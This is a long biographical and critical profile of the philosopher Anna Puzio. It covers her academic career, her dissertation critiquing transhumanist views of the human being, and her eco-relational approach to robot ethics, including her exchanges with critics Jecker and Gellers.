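# Anna Puzio: career, research and views on humans, robots and AI

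## Who is Anna Puzio, and what path led to Twente and Bern?

Anna Puzio is a philosopher and theologian who works on the ethics of technology and on how technology changes people's understanding of themselves. Puzio wrote a doctoral dissertation on the picture of the human being in transhumanism, the movement to change human beings radically through technology, for example by greatly extending their lives or uploading their minds to computers. In 2024 Puzio proposed an "eco-relational" approach to robot ethics, in which ethical concepts include relations with animals and technology from the start. Later papers extend that thinking to language models, religious robots and digital copies of people.

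Anna Puzio, a philosopher of robots, was a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Bern's Institute of Forensic Medicine in August 2026, according to the university's staff page *Dr. Anna Puzio*. Puzio also remained an affiliated researcher of Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies (ESDiT), the Dutch research programme that had earlier brought Puzio to the University of Twente.

### Studies and doctorate

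Puzio studied Catholic theology, philosophy, and German language and literature in Münster and Munich. The entry *Puzio, Anna 1994-* in RelBib, a library catalogue for the study of religion, lists two degrees, a Mag. and an M.A. Puzio completed a doctorate in philosophy in 2021 at the Munich School of Philosophy, a small Jesuit university, though the press tends to introduce Puzio as a theologian. In *Künstlich intelligent nach dem Menschen fragen* (2023), an interview on the Swiss Christian website Jesus.ch, Puzio mentioned having a theological background and now specialising in anthropology and ethics from a philosophical perspective.

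According to the University of Twente's staff profile, Puzio held a scholarship from the Hanns Seidel Foundation during the doctorate and belonged to a graduate college in Munich called "Ethics, Culture and Education for the 21st Century". The foundation is close to the CSU, Bavaria's conservative party. The college's members worked across disciplines on health and care, technology, education, psychology and culture. Puzio studied how the understanding of the human being and of the body changes as people use new technologies.

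That question belongs to philosophical anthropology, the branch of philosophy concerned with what a human being is. (English readers may think of fieldwork among other cultures, which is a different subject.) Within it, Puzio works on the anthropology of technology, the study of how technology changes what humans are and how they understand themselves. A technology can change one without the other. A pacemaker changes a body but may leave its owner's view of humanity as it was, while a machine that holds a fluent conversation may well change what people think is special about talking without changing anyone's body. Puzio's example for Jesus.ch was that people once worked out what being human means in relation to the clock, and now do so in relation to robots and AI.

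Puzio told David Brenner, in *Featured Interview*, that a long-standing interest in what a human being is had brought together theology, anthropology and the ethics of technology. Brenner chairs the board of AI and Faith, an organisation concerned with religion and AI, which Puzio joined as an adviser in May 2023. Puzio said that people define humans by contrast with machines, and so have to keep asking how the two differ in intelligence, emotions and autonomy. Puzio was already grouping animals with robots, as other non-human entities whose relationship to us needs explaining.

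The philosophical anthropology of technology is not yet an established discipline with a defined set of theories, least of all for emerging technologies, according to an abstract under Puzio's name on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers and their publications. Much of Puzio's work therefore involves developing theories as well as applying them.

After the doctorate, Puzio worked at Goethe University in Frankfurt and at the University of Vienna. Twente's profile gives no dates or job titles for these posts. AI and Faith's *Anna Puzio* also lists Münster among the universities where Puzio held positions, without a date.

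### The Network for Theology and AI

Together with other young theologians, among them Nicole Kunkel in Berlin, Puzio founded the Network for Theology and AI, or neth:KI (KI is German for AI). The exact founding date is unclear, but the network held its opening conference online on 8 and 9 October 2021, the year of Puzio's doctorate. In the programme, neth:KI's *Alexa, wie hast du's mit der Religion* (2021), the organisers complained that theologians had so far paid too little attention to digital technology, although it touched every theological discipline. They wanted to connect advanced students, doctoral candidates and postdocs across religions, countries and subjects. Puzio, listed under "Münster/München", spoke on how theology might deal with transhumanism and its quasi-religious motifs.

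Two years later Puzio told Jesus.ch that few researchers had worked on the topic at the time and that university chairs had hardly noticed it. The network was partly a response to researchers' isolation. Its members organise conferences and colloquia, edit books and support each other.

In May 2023, Puzio, Kunkel and the Protestant theologian Hendrik Klinge published the network's first book, *Alexa, wie hast du's mit der Religion?* (roughly, "Alexa, what about you and religion?"), which took its title from the conference. The title adapts a question Gretchen asks Faust in Goethe's *Faust*, and Germans still call the crucial question on a matter the "Gretchen question". The book is the first in the series *Theologie und Künstliche Intelligenz* and is free to download thanks to funding from Humboldt University in Berlin.

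Its thirteen chapters deal with transformations of religion, the body, war, theology and the picture of the human being. Puzio seems to have been the leading editor. Kutz (2024) infers this in *Der Tragödie erster Teil* from Puzio having written both the foreword to the series and the introduction to the volume. The introduction sets out ten theses on what theology and technology can offer each other. Puzio also contributed a chapter on religious robots, which Puzio considers possible and plausible in principle. In the next chapter, Klinge, a fellow editor, argues that a robot can never be religious, since it could at most hold that a god exists and could never acknowledge that god as its own. In the chapters on war, Kunkel wants humans to keep meaningful control over weapons that select targets automatically, while the rabbi and engineer Mois Navon thinks that replacing soldiers with such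 weapons might be a gain for human dignity.

Martin Kutz reviewed the volume warmly, but Kutz belongs to the network, so the criticisms carry more weight than the praise. Kutz writes that the contributors do not always make clear what they mean by AI or big data. Kutz also missed an engineer's perspective and any Islamic theology, which is an awkward omission for a network that calls itself interreligious. The group has continued to publish since. TU Dresden's *New Anthology* (2026) announced another collection, *Instrumente Gottes* ("Instruments of God"), on AI and robots as instruments in religious practice, and described neth:KI in the same notice.

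In a chapter of the 2023 book, Sven Nyholm, a philosopher who had given the keynote in 2021, takes up a debate that Puzio would soon join, about how people should treat humanoid robots. The underlying idea is moral status, which an entity has if the way others treat it matters for its own sake. Kicking a dog wrongs the dog itself, while kicking a vending machine may wrong its owner but not the machine. According to Kutz, Nyholm breaks the problem into three questions: whether robots can have morally relevant properties or capacities, whether they can imitate them, and whether they can represent or symbolise them.

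Philosophers use the term "properties approach" for the view that an entity's moral status or agency depends on its own properties, such as consciousness or sentience. The view is appealing because a dog's capacity for pain seems to be what makes kicking it wrong. But it is hard to apply to robots, since nobody agrees on what consciousness is or how to detect it in a machine. Puzio made this point to Jesus.ch and suggested that researchers turn to other questions rather than getting stuck on this one.

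### Twente and the idea of conceptual disruption

By then Puzio was working at Twente. The earliest firm date is 4 August 2023, when Jesus.ch listed Twente as Puzio's workplace. In the undated interview with Brenner, Puzio is also at Twente and the neth:KI book series is still in preparation, so the post probably began by spring 2023. The university calls Puzio a "researcher" in the ESDiT programme, and Kutz, more specifically, a postdoctoral researcher.

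ESDiT is a joint programme of several Dutch universities. The Dutch state funds it through Gravitation, a grant scheme for large, long-running research consortia. ESDiT's researchers study technologies that disrupt society. Such technologies can eliminate jobs and ruin business models, but they can also unsettle the concepts people use to judge them, which philosophers call conceptual disruption.

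The mechanical ventilator is the textbook case, because it changed medical practice and also forced people to decide what "dead" means. Doctors used to declare a person dead when heartbeat and breathing had stopped for good. The brain failed at about the same time, so nobody had to decide which of these failures counted as death. From the middle of the twentieth century, ventilators could keep a patient's lungs and heart going after the brain had irreversibly stopped working. No measurement could settle whether such a patient was alive, because doctors already knew all the relevant facts but lacked a concept that fitted them. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed defining death by the loss of brain function, and many countries later wrote similar definitions into law.

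At Twente and afterwards, Puzio has looked for the same effect in moral vocabulary. *AI and the Disruption of Personhood* (2025) is about whether the moral concept of a person could apply to chatbots, avatars and robots, or whether such systems could become part of a human being's personhood. The parallel with the ventilator is open to doubt. Perhaps the old concept already covers the new cases by excluding them, in which case chatbots confuse people about who is a person without disrupting the concept. This disagreement underlies much of Puzio's writing, and pointing out that the technology is new cannot settle it.

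The idea also has consequences for policy. PhilPeople lists a paper on the European Union's AI Act, a law that sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. Puzio and her co-authors support the law but consider risk assessment too narrow by itself, because regulators would also have to follow how AI affects the wider social and technical setting in which people develop and use it. A risk assessor can ask how likely a system is to violate someone's autonomy, but the assessment doesn't cover how the system might change what people understand by autonomy.

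Two bodies of theory shape how Puzio handles such concepts. A relational approach holds that moral standing or agency depends at least partly on relations between entities, so a robot's place in a household or temple can matter as well as its circuitry. The approach predates Puzio's work. *Not Relational Enough?* (2024), which introduced the eco-relational proposal, criticizes other relationalists for studying relationships with robots at length without letting those relationships inform ethical concepts like autonomy, agency and responsibility.

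New materialism, the other influence, is a body of theory associated above all with the physicist and philosopher Karen Barad and the historian of science Donna Haraway. It holds that humans and things form each other, and that things can have agency. Non-human agency means the capacity of animals, machines or other things to shape what happens, and it does not require a human-like will. A smartwatch, the kind of everyday device that has interested Puzio since the dissertation, is one example. Its owner sets a target of ten thousand steps, starts taking the stairs to reach it, and after a while feels lazy on a day of eight thousand. The watch has no will, but the owner's habits and self-image would have been different without it, and a new materialist considers that enough to speak of agency. Critics can object that "agency" then means no more than having effects.

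### Research stays and the post in Bern

Puzio also did research in Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley, though the sources differ a little on the details. Kutz describes Puzio as a postdoctoral researcher at Twente and Oxford at the same time, while AI and Faith mentions "positions" at all three universities. Bern says only that Puzio has conducted research at all three, which is the safest wording. One firm date for Oxford is 18 October 2023, when Puzio gave a talk on robots, ethics and close relationships with non-human entities, hosted by the philosopher John Tasioulas. The University of Oxford's *Dr Anna Puzio* lists the speaker's affiliation as Twente. A research stay at Oxford alongside the Twente post would fit all these accounts. The Berkeley stay included the spring of 2025, since Puzio and the ethicist Alexander Filipović wrote from California about the newly elected American pope and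 what his election had to do with AI. None of the institutions gives dates for Cambridge.

The end date of the Twente post is not public either. Several outdated profiles still list Puzio at Twente, including *Anna Puzio* from 4TU, the federation of Dutch technical universities, and *Anna Puzio* from PhilPeople. An archived copy of the University of Bern's *Anna Puzio* shows that the post there had begun by 25 November 2025.

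The University of Bern's department of forensic molecular biology has work for a philosopher of technology. Its current topics include ethical and legal issues in forensic genetics, alongside DNA transfer and population genetics. The department had also been looking for an ethicist. *Postdoc Position in Bioethics* invited applications by 1 December 2024 for a two-year post, and *Job in Bern (CH)* offered 22 months on the same project, with a deadline of 31 July 2025.

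The Swiss National Science Foundation funds the project, which concerns forensic frequency databases. When DNA from a crime scene matches a suspect, the strength of the evidence depends on how common that DNA profile is in the population, which the databases are used to estimate. Courts also rely on them in paternity cases. The databases grew out of more than two decades of separate research projects, and the ethical status of some of the older data is unclear or questionable. The successful candidate was to help sort the entries by ethical criteria and consult stakeholders about what to do with the doubtful ones.

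Puzio probably holds this post. The institute matches, the second deadline fell a few months before Puzio's name appeared in Bern, and the advertisement asked for a doctorate with a background in bioethics, applied ethics or a related field. But neither advertisement names Puzio, and Bern's staff page names no project. That page lists a membership in the Critical Data Lab at Humboldt University and research interests ranging from grief bots to artificial wombs, but not forensic genetics.

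## What did the doctoral work find wrong with transhumanism?

Puzio started the dissertation hoping that transhumanists had something to offer contemporary philosophical anthropology. By the end, as Puzio told Brenner, their statements about human beings had turned out to be reductionist and at odds with the science they invoked. The published version, *Über-Menschen* (2022), has a pun for a title. *Übermenschen* are superhumans, while *über Menschen* means "about people", and Puzio thinks that anyone who designs a superhuman also makes claims about people as they are now. (The title does not refer to Nietzsche's superman.)

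Puzio asks what assumptions transhumanists make about the human being, mostly without stating them, and whether philosophers could build on these assumptions. Puzio focuses on six authors: the philosophers Nick Bostrom, David Pearce and Max More, the designer Natasha Vita-More, the sociologist James Hughes, and Aubrey de Grey, who researches ageing. Earlier scholars had mostly discussed the movement's famous visions, so Puzio works from what these six wrote. This is difficult because many of the texts are web pages that their authors keep revising or take down. Puzio also promises to judge the arguments without bringing in outside criteria.

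The publisher calls the book the first philosophical study of transhumanist anthropology. That claim depends on treating theology as separate from philosophy, since Caroline Helmus had already published a theological book on transhumanism's view of the human being in 2020.

### Transhumanists and posthumanists

The first of the book's three parts describes transhumanism and distinguishes it from posthumanism. Puzio had already made this distinction in *Zwischen Ent- und Begrenzung* (2020), following the philosopher Janina Loh. Transhumanists want to use technology to transform human beings, while technological posthumanists want an artificial being to replace the human species.

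The theologian Steffi Fabricius also lists each camp's projects in a review, *›Superhappiness‹, ›Superintelligenz‹ und ›nichts weiter als ein Haufen Neuronen und Synapsen‹* (2023). Transhumanist projects include radical life extension, human enhancement, the fusion of body and technology, and cryonics, the freezing of the dead at −196 °C in the hope of reviving them later. (Alcor, a large American cryonics organisation, had frozen 176 people by the time of Puzio's 2020 article.) Posthumanist projects include mind uploading, artificial superintelligence and the singularity, a point at which machine progress outpaces human understanding.

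In practice, the distinction separates ideas more clearly than people. Bostrom, one of the six transhumanists, is best known for a book on superintelligence, and Puzio writes in *The Future of Humanity* (2023), an English account of the dissertation's argument, that many transhumanists strive for mind uploading.

Critical posthumanists, such as Donna Haraway, have little in common with either camp. They want to replace the traditional humanist view of the human being, but they don't seek to replace humans.

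### The charges

The second part, by far the longest, sorts the transhumanists' arguments into five "discourses", about human nature, the human being as a machine, genes, the brain, and the relation of body and mind. According to Fabricius, Puzio thinks that some of these prepared the way for others. Transhumanists took the language of information processing from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and organisms, and applied it first to genes and later to neurons.

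Transhumanists tend to describe human nature as flawed and say people need technical improvement to reach their full potential. Max More wrote an open letter to nature on the subject, and Puzio's chapter uses its salutation, "Dear Mother Nature", in the title. Puzio objects that transhumanists treat human nature as something fixed that can be described, but never describe it. Without a description, nobody can check whether a given change fulfils human nature or damages it. Puzio is equally suspicious of people who reject a technology because it supposedly goes against human nature.

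Transhumanists can answer part of this criticism. Max More also wrote that "Humanity is a temporary stage along the evolutionary pathway", which doesn't sound like belief in a fixed essence. But if human nature has no fixed essence, it has no "full potential" to fulfil either, and transhumanists need some other reason for calling the next stage higher.

The chapter on genetics is a good example of how Puzio argues. Hughes, Bostrom and Pearce trace character, emotions, intelligence, moral choices and even happiness to genes. If they are right, some genes are good and others bad, and strengthening the good ones and removing the bad ones would produce a better person with a better life.

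Puzio uses the philosophy of genetics to challenge the first step. What a stretch of DNA does depends on conditions in the cell and on the environment, so a gene does not contain a trait in the way a sentence contains a meaning. The process also has no goal. The word "gene" is closer to a label for a temporary functional unit, because a gene is not an object with a fixed place on the DNA. Puzio concludes that nobody can "rewrite" genes, "cut them out" or transfer them to machines, as transhumanists propose.

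This implies that a genetic engineer has nothing to cut. I think most geneticists would say that goes too far, since doctors already treat sickle cell disease by editing patients' blood stem cells with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. Puzio's own 2023 article lists CRISPR among today's methods of body optimisation.

Sickle cell disease does support the more modest point that whether a gene variant is "good" or "bad" depends on context. Two copies of the variant cause the disease, but one copy protects against malaria, so its value depends on how many copies a person has and where they live. Variants that affect intelligence and temperament are even harder to label, because thousands of them each contribute a little.

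Transhumanists can concede all of this. In 2014 Bostrom and Carl Shulman estimated how much parents could gain by selecting embryos for intelligence, and their calculation relied on many genetic variants of small effect rather than an "intelligence gene". Puzio's argument counts against the crude picture of good and bad genes, but someone who objects to embryo selection needs a different argument.

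**The brain and mind uploading.** Puzio finds the same pattern in what transhumanists write about the brain. Hughes, for instance, attributes moral decisions, addictions and emotions to the brain. Puzio calls this "cerebrocentrism" and counters it with the work of Thomas Fuchs, a psychiatrist and philosopher. Fuchs describes three loops, one between brain and body, another that includes the environment, and a third between people. Fear, for example, involves a racing heart and something to be afraid of, and often the look on someone else's face.

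Mind uploading depends on ignoring these loops. A scanner would read the brain, a computer would run the result, and the person would live on there after the body died. Puzio points out that the plan treats mind, consciousness, personality and reason as one thing that can be copied. It also requires a person to be information that can move to any material and last forever, with the body as a mere carrier. But Puzio finds no definition of this information in transhumanist writing. Puzio considers uploading implausible because a brain cannot function in isolation.

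Humanity+, the movement's main organisation, has a reply in its *Transhumanist FAQ*, which Puzio relies on heavily. It says that an upload could have a simulated body with the same sensations, or rent a robot. Fuchs's argument shows that a scan of the brain alone would not be enough, but it doesn't rule out simulating the brain, body and surroundings together, including the loops between them.

Whether such a simulation would have a mind depends on functionalism, the view that anything that plays the role of a mental state has that state. Puzio accuses transhumanists of mixing functionalism with physicalism, the view that everything is physical, and with dualism, the view that mind and body are distinct. Of the other two views, only dualism conflicts with physicalism, since functionalism fits easily with it. The mixture also comes from several authors, and Puzio herself says that transhumanism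 has no unified doctrine, so their disagreements don't show that any of them is inconsistent.

In her 2020 article, Puzio connects these cases by arguing that transhumanists promise to remove human limits but first have to reduce the human being to genes, neurons or data, because otherwise the engineering would not look easy. Language helps them do this, as Puzio finds them using metaphors such as the "genetic code" and the "book of life" as literal descriptions.

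Transhumanists defend their programme by appealing to morphological freedom, the idea that people own their bodies and may alter them as they like. Puzio replies that people choose under the pressure of social norms, and that anyone who plans an improvement has already decided what counts as a defect. Puzio identifies intelligence, fitness, beauty and youth among transhumanism's goals, along with eliminating disability, illness and old age. In Puzio's view, this discriminates against disabled, sick and older people. Puzio argues that the programme, applied consistently, would mean selecting among human beings, which comes close to eugenics.

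Puzio told Brenner that transhumanists also discriminate against women. In Fabricius's summary, this is part of a broader complaint that transhumanists neglect differences of gender, culture and wealth when they decide what is desirable. Puzio noted in 2020 that most members of Humanity+ are men.

Most doctors want to abolish diseases without thinking less of the people who have them. The charge is stronger where transhumanists measure lives by productivity. Puzio's example is Bostrom's "algorithmic economy", in which incomes fall so far that people save money by living as brains in tanks. This is poor evidence of what Bostrom wants, because he describes that future in *Superintelligence* as one of several bleak possibilities.

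Puzio's most serious charge is that transhumanism has "proto-totalitarian" aspects. Hannah Arendt identified three elements in totalitarian ideologies: constant movement, detachment from reality and experience, and a style of proof that deduces everything from one premise. Puzio finds all three in transhumanism. This is hard to reconcile with Puzio's promise to use no outside criteria. Transhumanists themselves appeal to genetics, so Puzio can fairly hold them to it, but they never adopted Arendt's criteria. The label also seems strong for a movement whose own FAQ calls it "loosely defined".

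### Smartwatches and the inclusive body

After rejecting transhumanism as a basis, Puzio turns in the third part to what people already do to their bodies. They have always trained, dieted, marked their skin and taken stimulants such as caffeine. Now they also wear smartwatches, track their meals with apps and pay for cosmetic surgery. Puzio treats these practices separately because most of these people belong to no movement and have no plan to transform humanity. Checking their pulse after a run doesn't commit them to any theory of genes or uploading, so the case against transhumanism mostly doesn't apply to them.

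Puzio notes "astonishing similarities" between the goals of transhumanism and those of ordinary society, and the worry about norms also applies to television shows like *Germany's Next Topmodel*. People distance themselves from their bodies while also valuing them more. Puzio suggests that as technology makes life more abstract, the body becomes an anchor because it is concrete and always there.

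Puzio draws on the American philosopher Don Ihde, who studied how technologies come between people and the world, to explain how devices change this relationship. Someone who wears glasses looks through them and soon stops noticing them. Someone who wears a pulse monitor has to interpret the number it shows, and may learn from the screen that they slept badly before they feel tired. In Puzio's view, it is this use, not the device itself, that changes how people understand their bodies.

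Puzio then asks whether technology can be part of the body. The book introduces this question with the film hero Iron Man, Tony Stark, who tells the US Senate that he and his armour are one, though he remains Tony Stark when he takes it off. Puzio's answer builds on Haraway's figure of the cyborg, which blurs the lines between human and machine, human and animal, and man and woman. On this account, bodies are changeable, differ from one another and can include technology. Puzio calls the account inclusive because it treats a person with a prosthesis as no less complete than anyone else. Puzio deliberately does not develop it into a systematic theory.

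Fabricius likes this turn but finds the concept of the cyborg unclear. Puzio takes up the claim that we are all cyborgs already, and Fabricius doubts whether that follows. The doubt is reasonable, because if everyone is a cyborg, the word can't be used to distinguish someone with a brain implant from someone with a pencil, though the two may need very different rules.

"The Entangled Human Being" (2024) develops the account with new materialism, drawing on Karen Barad as well as Haraway. In the book, Puzio mostly asks how technology changes people and whether it can belong to their bodies. Barad goes further, holding that things do not exist separately before they enter into relations. For example, a resting heart rate of 58 depends on a heart, a sensor and a formula for averaging. Puzio describes the aim in *Philosophical Anthropology of Technology*, a project summary, as a relational approach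 that foregrounds the relationship with the non-human. However, this approach makes transhumanism harder to criticise. If humans and technology have always formed each other, a transhumanist can present the next implant as more of the same, and Puzio needs a separate ethical argument to say which entanglements are bad.

### What the reviewers made of it

Reviews of the book appeared in journals from several fields. Pascal Henke (2023) reviewed it in *Anthropos*, a journal of anthropology and linguistics, together with a collection on mind uploading and the hope of resurrection. Martin Janda (2024) reviewed it for a media studies journal. In a sentence that booksellers now quote, Armin Grunwald (2023), who works on technology assessment, praised it in *Philosophy, Theology and the Sciences* as a "systematically elaborated" contribution to the debate, especially on its anthropological premises.

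In a review in *Ethik und Gesellschaft*, Fabricius calls the book long overdue on the German market and useful as a reference work. Fabricius commends Puzio for avoiding both fear of technology and enthusiasm for it, but thinks the relation between anthropology and ethics still needs work.

Hans-Dieter Mutschler (2023), a philosopher of biology, was much harsher in *Theologische Revue*. He agrees that transhumanism is an ideology built on muddled popular science, but complains that Puzio ignores the laws of nature, since entropy makes complex things decay. This is his weakest objection. Organisms take in energy and repair themselves, so entropy makes a very long life hard to sustain but not impossible. His objection that Puzio doesn't discuss money or weapons is stronger. Companies can profit from transhumanist promises without believing them, and the American military has worked on exoskeletons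 that would let soldiers march 50 kilometres carrying 100 kilograms.

Mutschler's philosophical objection concerns two German words for the body. *Körper* is the body as a physical object, which a surgeon can repair, and *Leib* is the body as a person lives and feels it. Puzio rejects the distinction as dualist and speaks only of the *Körper*. Mutschler replies that the words name two aspects of one thing, much as syntax and meaning are aspects of one language, and that anyone who gives up the *Leib* has already described the human being in an engineer's terms. The objection has some force, because Puzio relies on Fuchs to argue against the transhumanists, and Fuchs uses the distinction. Puzio could answer that a prosthesis can become part of the body as its wearer feels it, so the border between the two aspects shifts with technology, but she would still need a word for the body as its wearer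 feels it.

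## What is the eco-relational approach, and does it survive its critics?

In the dissertation, Puzio came to see people and technology as entangled, and the eco-relational approach applies that view to robots. Philosophers usually define autonomy, responsibility or agency with humans in mind and then ask whether a robot qualifies. Puzio (2024) argues in *Not Relational Enough?* that such definitions settle the answer in advance, and that these concepts should include relations with animals and machines from the start. The "eco" comes from the Greek *oikos*, house. Puzio prefers it to "environment", which puts humans in the middle and everything else around them.

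The eco-relational approach explains a good deal about how robots change what people do, but much less about whether anyone can wrong a robot, the question most critics want answered.

### The two approaches Puzio rejects

On the properties approach, a philosopher picks out the property that matters and then checks who has it. Kenneth Einar Himma, for example, bases moral agency on consciousness, while Robert Sparrow ties moral status to the capacity to suffer. (A moral agent can act rightly or wrongly. A baby has moral status but is not yet a moral agent.)

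Puzio credits the objections about defining and detecting consciousness to David Gunkel, an American philosopher of technology who wrote *Robot Rights*. She adds that an approach based on properties requires someone to rank them, for example by deciding whether sentience counts for more than intelligence. Any list of typically human traits also discriminates against people who lack some of them.

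That last objection is stronger against some lists than others. A ranking by intelligence might put a newborn below a clever crow, but a newborn can feel pain, which is one reason Peter Singer based his animal ethics on suffering. Puzio also points out that people once denied that women and slaves could reason and that animals could feel. They were wrong about the facts, so this history shows how badly people judge who has a property, but it leaves open whether the property matters.

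Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, start instead from people's encounters with an entity. In *Towards a social-relational approach*, part of a 2010 article on robot rights, Coeckelbergh proposed to drop the demand for certain knowledge of what an entity is really like and to focus on how its features appear to people in a concrete relation with it, and in the social structures around that relation. Gunkel thinks that people first treat someone as socially significant and then project the relevant properties onto them. Owners of AIBO, a robotic dog, held funerals when spare parts ran out, and soldiers have risked their lives for robots they knew to be machines. In *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025) restate the view against traditional criteria such as rationality, sentience and species membership.

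Puzio calls this the "as-if properties approach", because people treat the robot as if it had a mind. One problem is that the same robot can look like a friend to its owner and an appliance to the neighbour. Another is that concepts like dignity are supposed to protect people regardless of how they appear to others. Puzio's main complaint, reflected in the article's title, is that Gunkel and Coeckelbergh still begin with a human and a robot as separate individuals who then form a relationship. The properties that people project onto the robot are also still human ones.

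### From properties to hybrid action

Puzio wants to show that the separation comes too late, because non-humans are already involved in the properties themselves. Many of the examples come from the philosopher Glen Mazis. Birds use "mental maps" to return to old feeding spots, but they know the way through their bodies' sense of the surroundings, not by consulting a map as a hiker does. Puzio counts this as knowledge and memory, though not of the human kind. It would likewise be a mistake to call a dolphin unintelligent because it can't operate a computer.

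Puzio argues that if properties depend so heavily on bodies and situations, nobody simply *has* them. Intelligence is something a being does, as when a pianist plays a piece from muscle memory, so verbs such as "knowing" and "feeling" describe it better than nouns.

This is hard to accept without qualification. A patient under general anaesthetic knows and feels nothing, but everyone in the operating theatre still owes that patient care. Defenders of the properties approach can explain why, since they usually treat sentience as a capacity, which the patient keeps while unconscious. If sentience is only an activity, Puzio needs another explanation and doesn't give one.

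The surgeon in that operating theatre is a better example for Puzio's argument. With a da Vinci surgical robot, the surgeon sits at a console and steers instruments inside the patient's body. The robot offers a better view and more precise movements, which makes some new procedures possible, and the team has to communicate differently. Surgeons using older models couldn't feel the tissue resist, so they learned to judge by eye how hard a thread was pulling. Surgeons who operate only by hand don't need that skill, and the robot doesn't have it.

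Puzio calls such an operation a "hybrid action", in which the surgeon and the robot adapt to each other and the result is more than the sum of their work. She somewhat overstates the robot's part when she writes that it suggests breaks or other approaches, since the da Vinci systems in most hospitals mainly carry out the surgeon's hand movements. The example still works, because non-human agency requires only that the robot shapes what happens, and it clearly does.

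If an instrument tears an artery during surgery, an investigator who looks only at the surgeon's decisions may overlook a misleading display or a training course that was too short. The idea of hybrid action helps find such causes, but it doesn't settle who is liable. Puzio discusses two scholars who tried to rethink moral agency along these lines, and neither blames the machine. F. Allan Hanson speaks of "joint responsibility" but gives the human will a special role. Peter-Paul Verbeek locates morality in the relations between people and things, without treating technologies as moral agents.

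A robot doesn't gain moral status by helping to shape an operation, and Puzio doesn't claim that it does. Her article contains no test for which robots have moral status. She also concedes that ethics can't rest on relationships alone, because how people treat an entity can't depend only on their subjective relationship with it. She accepts, too, that law and politics rely on distinctions between kinds of entity.

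The approach Puzio favours most, new materialism, goes further and holds that relations come before the things they relate, but the article leaves it out of the main argument. New materialism would make it even harder to say who makes a decision and who answers for it, if a person is nothing apart from relations.

### Can sentience be relational and still matter?

Much of the dispute turns on an inference that readers can easily take from the article:

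1. Sentience exists only in a body that interacts with its surroundings.
2. So sentience is relational.
3. So sentience cannot be what gives an entity moral status.

Puzio argues for the first two steps. She is more careful about the third, concluding that philosophers must question whether properties can serve as a basis for ethical concepts at all.

The third step doesn't follow. A flame can't exist without fuel and oxygen, but the flame is still what burns a hand. Similarly, a dog can feel pain only because it has nerves, a body and a world that can hurt it, but the pain is still what makes kicking the dog wrong. Puzio would need to add the premise that only something an entity has independently of everything else can ground moral status. Someone who bases animal ethics on suffering has no reason to accept that premise.

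The word "relational" also has two meanings here. A dog's sentience depends on relations between its body and its surroundings, while the debate about robot rights concerns a robot's relations with people who care about it. A stray dog that no human has ever met still has a body and surroundings, and it can suffer.

Puzio could answer that the properties approach is, by definition, about what an entity has in itself, so showing that sentience is relational would refute it. But this would achieve little, because the approach's defenders could drop the words "in itself" and still ask whether the animal suffers.

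Puzio's argument does change how researchers should look for feeling. If minds depend on bodies, they should look for signs that suit an octopus or a bird, not for human ones. But embodiment may also make sentient machines less likely. Thomas Fuchs thinks that feeling depends on a whole living organism, which gives him a reason to doubt that a robot with cameras and motors feels anything. Puzio uses his work to connect humans with robots, but it can equally be used to distinguish them.

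### The exchange with Jecker

The bioethicist Nancy Jecker published a commentary in the same journal in 2024. She is a fairly sympathetic critic, having defended relational accounts of robots' moral standing herself. She reads Puzio as offering an "extremely relational" view of personhood. Puzio (2024) replies in *Towards an Eco-Relational Approach* that her original article wasn't about personhood, but discusses it anyway.

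Jecker suggests that personhood might rest on something non-relational, namely pre-reflective self-awareness. This is the sense of being the one who has an experience, before any thinking about oneself. Two friends may share their joy at some news, but each still feels it from the inside. Puzio answers that humans have lived in relation to others from the beginning, so assuming a consciousness that emerges independently of others is highly speculative.

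Puzio's reply may be right about where self-awareness comes from, but it doesn't answer Jecker's objection, which is about what self-awareness is like once it exists. Other people may have fed a child, taught the child the word "toothache" and caused the toothache with sweets, but only the child feels it.

Jecker also worries about how the approach affects familiar debates, such as the one over care robots. Critics of these robots say they may replace human relationships with worse ones. But if humans and non-humans partly make up each other's identity, no "pure" human remains for a machine to replace, and Jecker calls the result "a jumble". Puzio accepts the premise, noting that people depend on bacteria, insects, food and other people, and finds the idea of a "pure human" as doubtful as that of a fixed "human nature", which Puzio had already rejected. But Puzio writes that the goal is not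 to erase all differences, since humans, animals and machines each have their own way of being.

Puzio has the stronger argument here, although the reply works by making the approach more ordinary. A care home that dismisses its nurses and buys robots has replaced people with machines, even if human bodies depend on gut bacteria. Residents can object to this without a theory of pure humanity, and their objection is compatible with the eco-relational approach.

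Their sharpest disagreement is about law. Jecker suggests that one could accept the relational account as complicated metaphysics but keep it apart from courts and practical ethics, which would go on holding individuals accountable. Puzio rejects this separation and points to lawyers who are already looking beyond the division between persons and things. Eva Bernet Kempers sees European jurisdictions moving towards a further category for animals. Kamil Mamak argues that criminal law should protect people's relationships with robots, and Diana Mocanu proposes partial legal capacity for AI.

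These proposals show that lawyers can invent new categories, but not that they need Puzio's account of properties to do so. Corporations have long had legal personality, and no court had to decide what a corporation is made of in relation to its surroundings. Puzio admits in a footnote that most of the approaches remain centred on humans and that many rely on properties such as sentience. The original article also described a gap between the relational subject and the one who acts and takes responsibility. Puzio wants to close this gap but doesn't yet say how a judge would assign guilt after a hybrid action.

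### The exchange with Gellers

Joshua Gellers, who has written a book on rights for robots, criticizes Puzio's approach in *Not Ecological Enough* (2024). According to the abstract, the approach helps to explain how morally significant properties work in experience, but it starts from single concepts when it should start from ethical systems. Gellers also accuses Puzio of misrepresenting earlier relational work.

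In *From an Eco-Relational Approach to Ecologically Responsible Robot Ethics* (2024), Puzio answers that the aim was to criticise robot ethics from within, because starting from deep ecology or care ethics would have imported assumptions that robot ethicists don't share. This is a fair defence, but the method limits what the argument can achieve, because showing that a field's concepts are too narrow doesn't yet supply better ones.

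The dispute about earlier work is partly about the word "us". Coeckelbergh writes of properties as they appear "to us", and Gellers reads "us" as including the non-human world. On that reading, the relational approach was never as human-centred as Puzio says. Puzio calls this idea interesting but vague, and asks how it is supposed to work. That is a reasonable question, although one could ask it about the eco-relational approach too. A biologist might be able to study how a robot vacuum cleaner appears to a cat, but it is much less clear what moral weight the cat's view should have.

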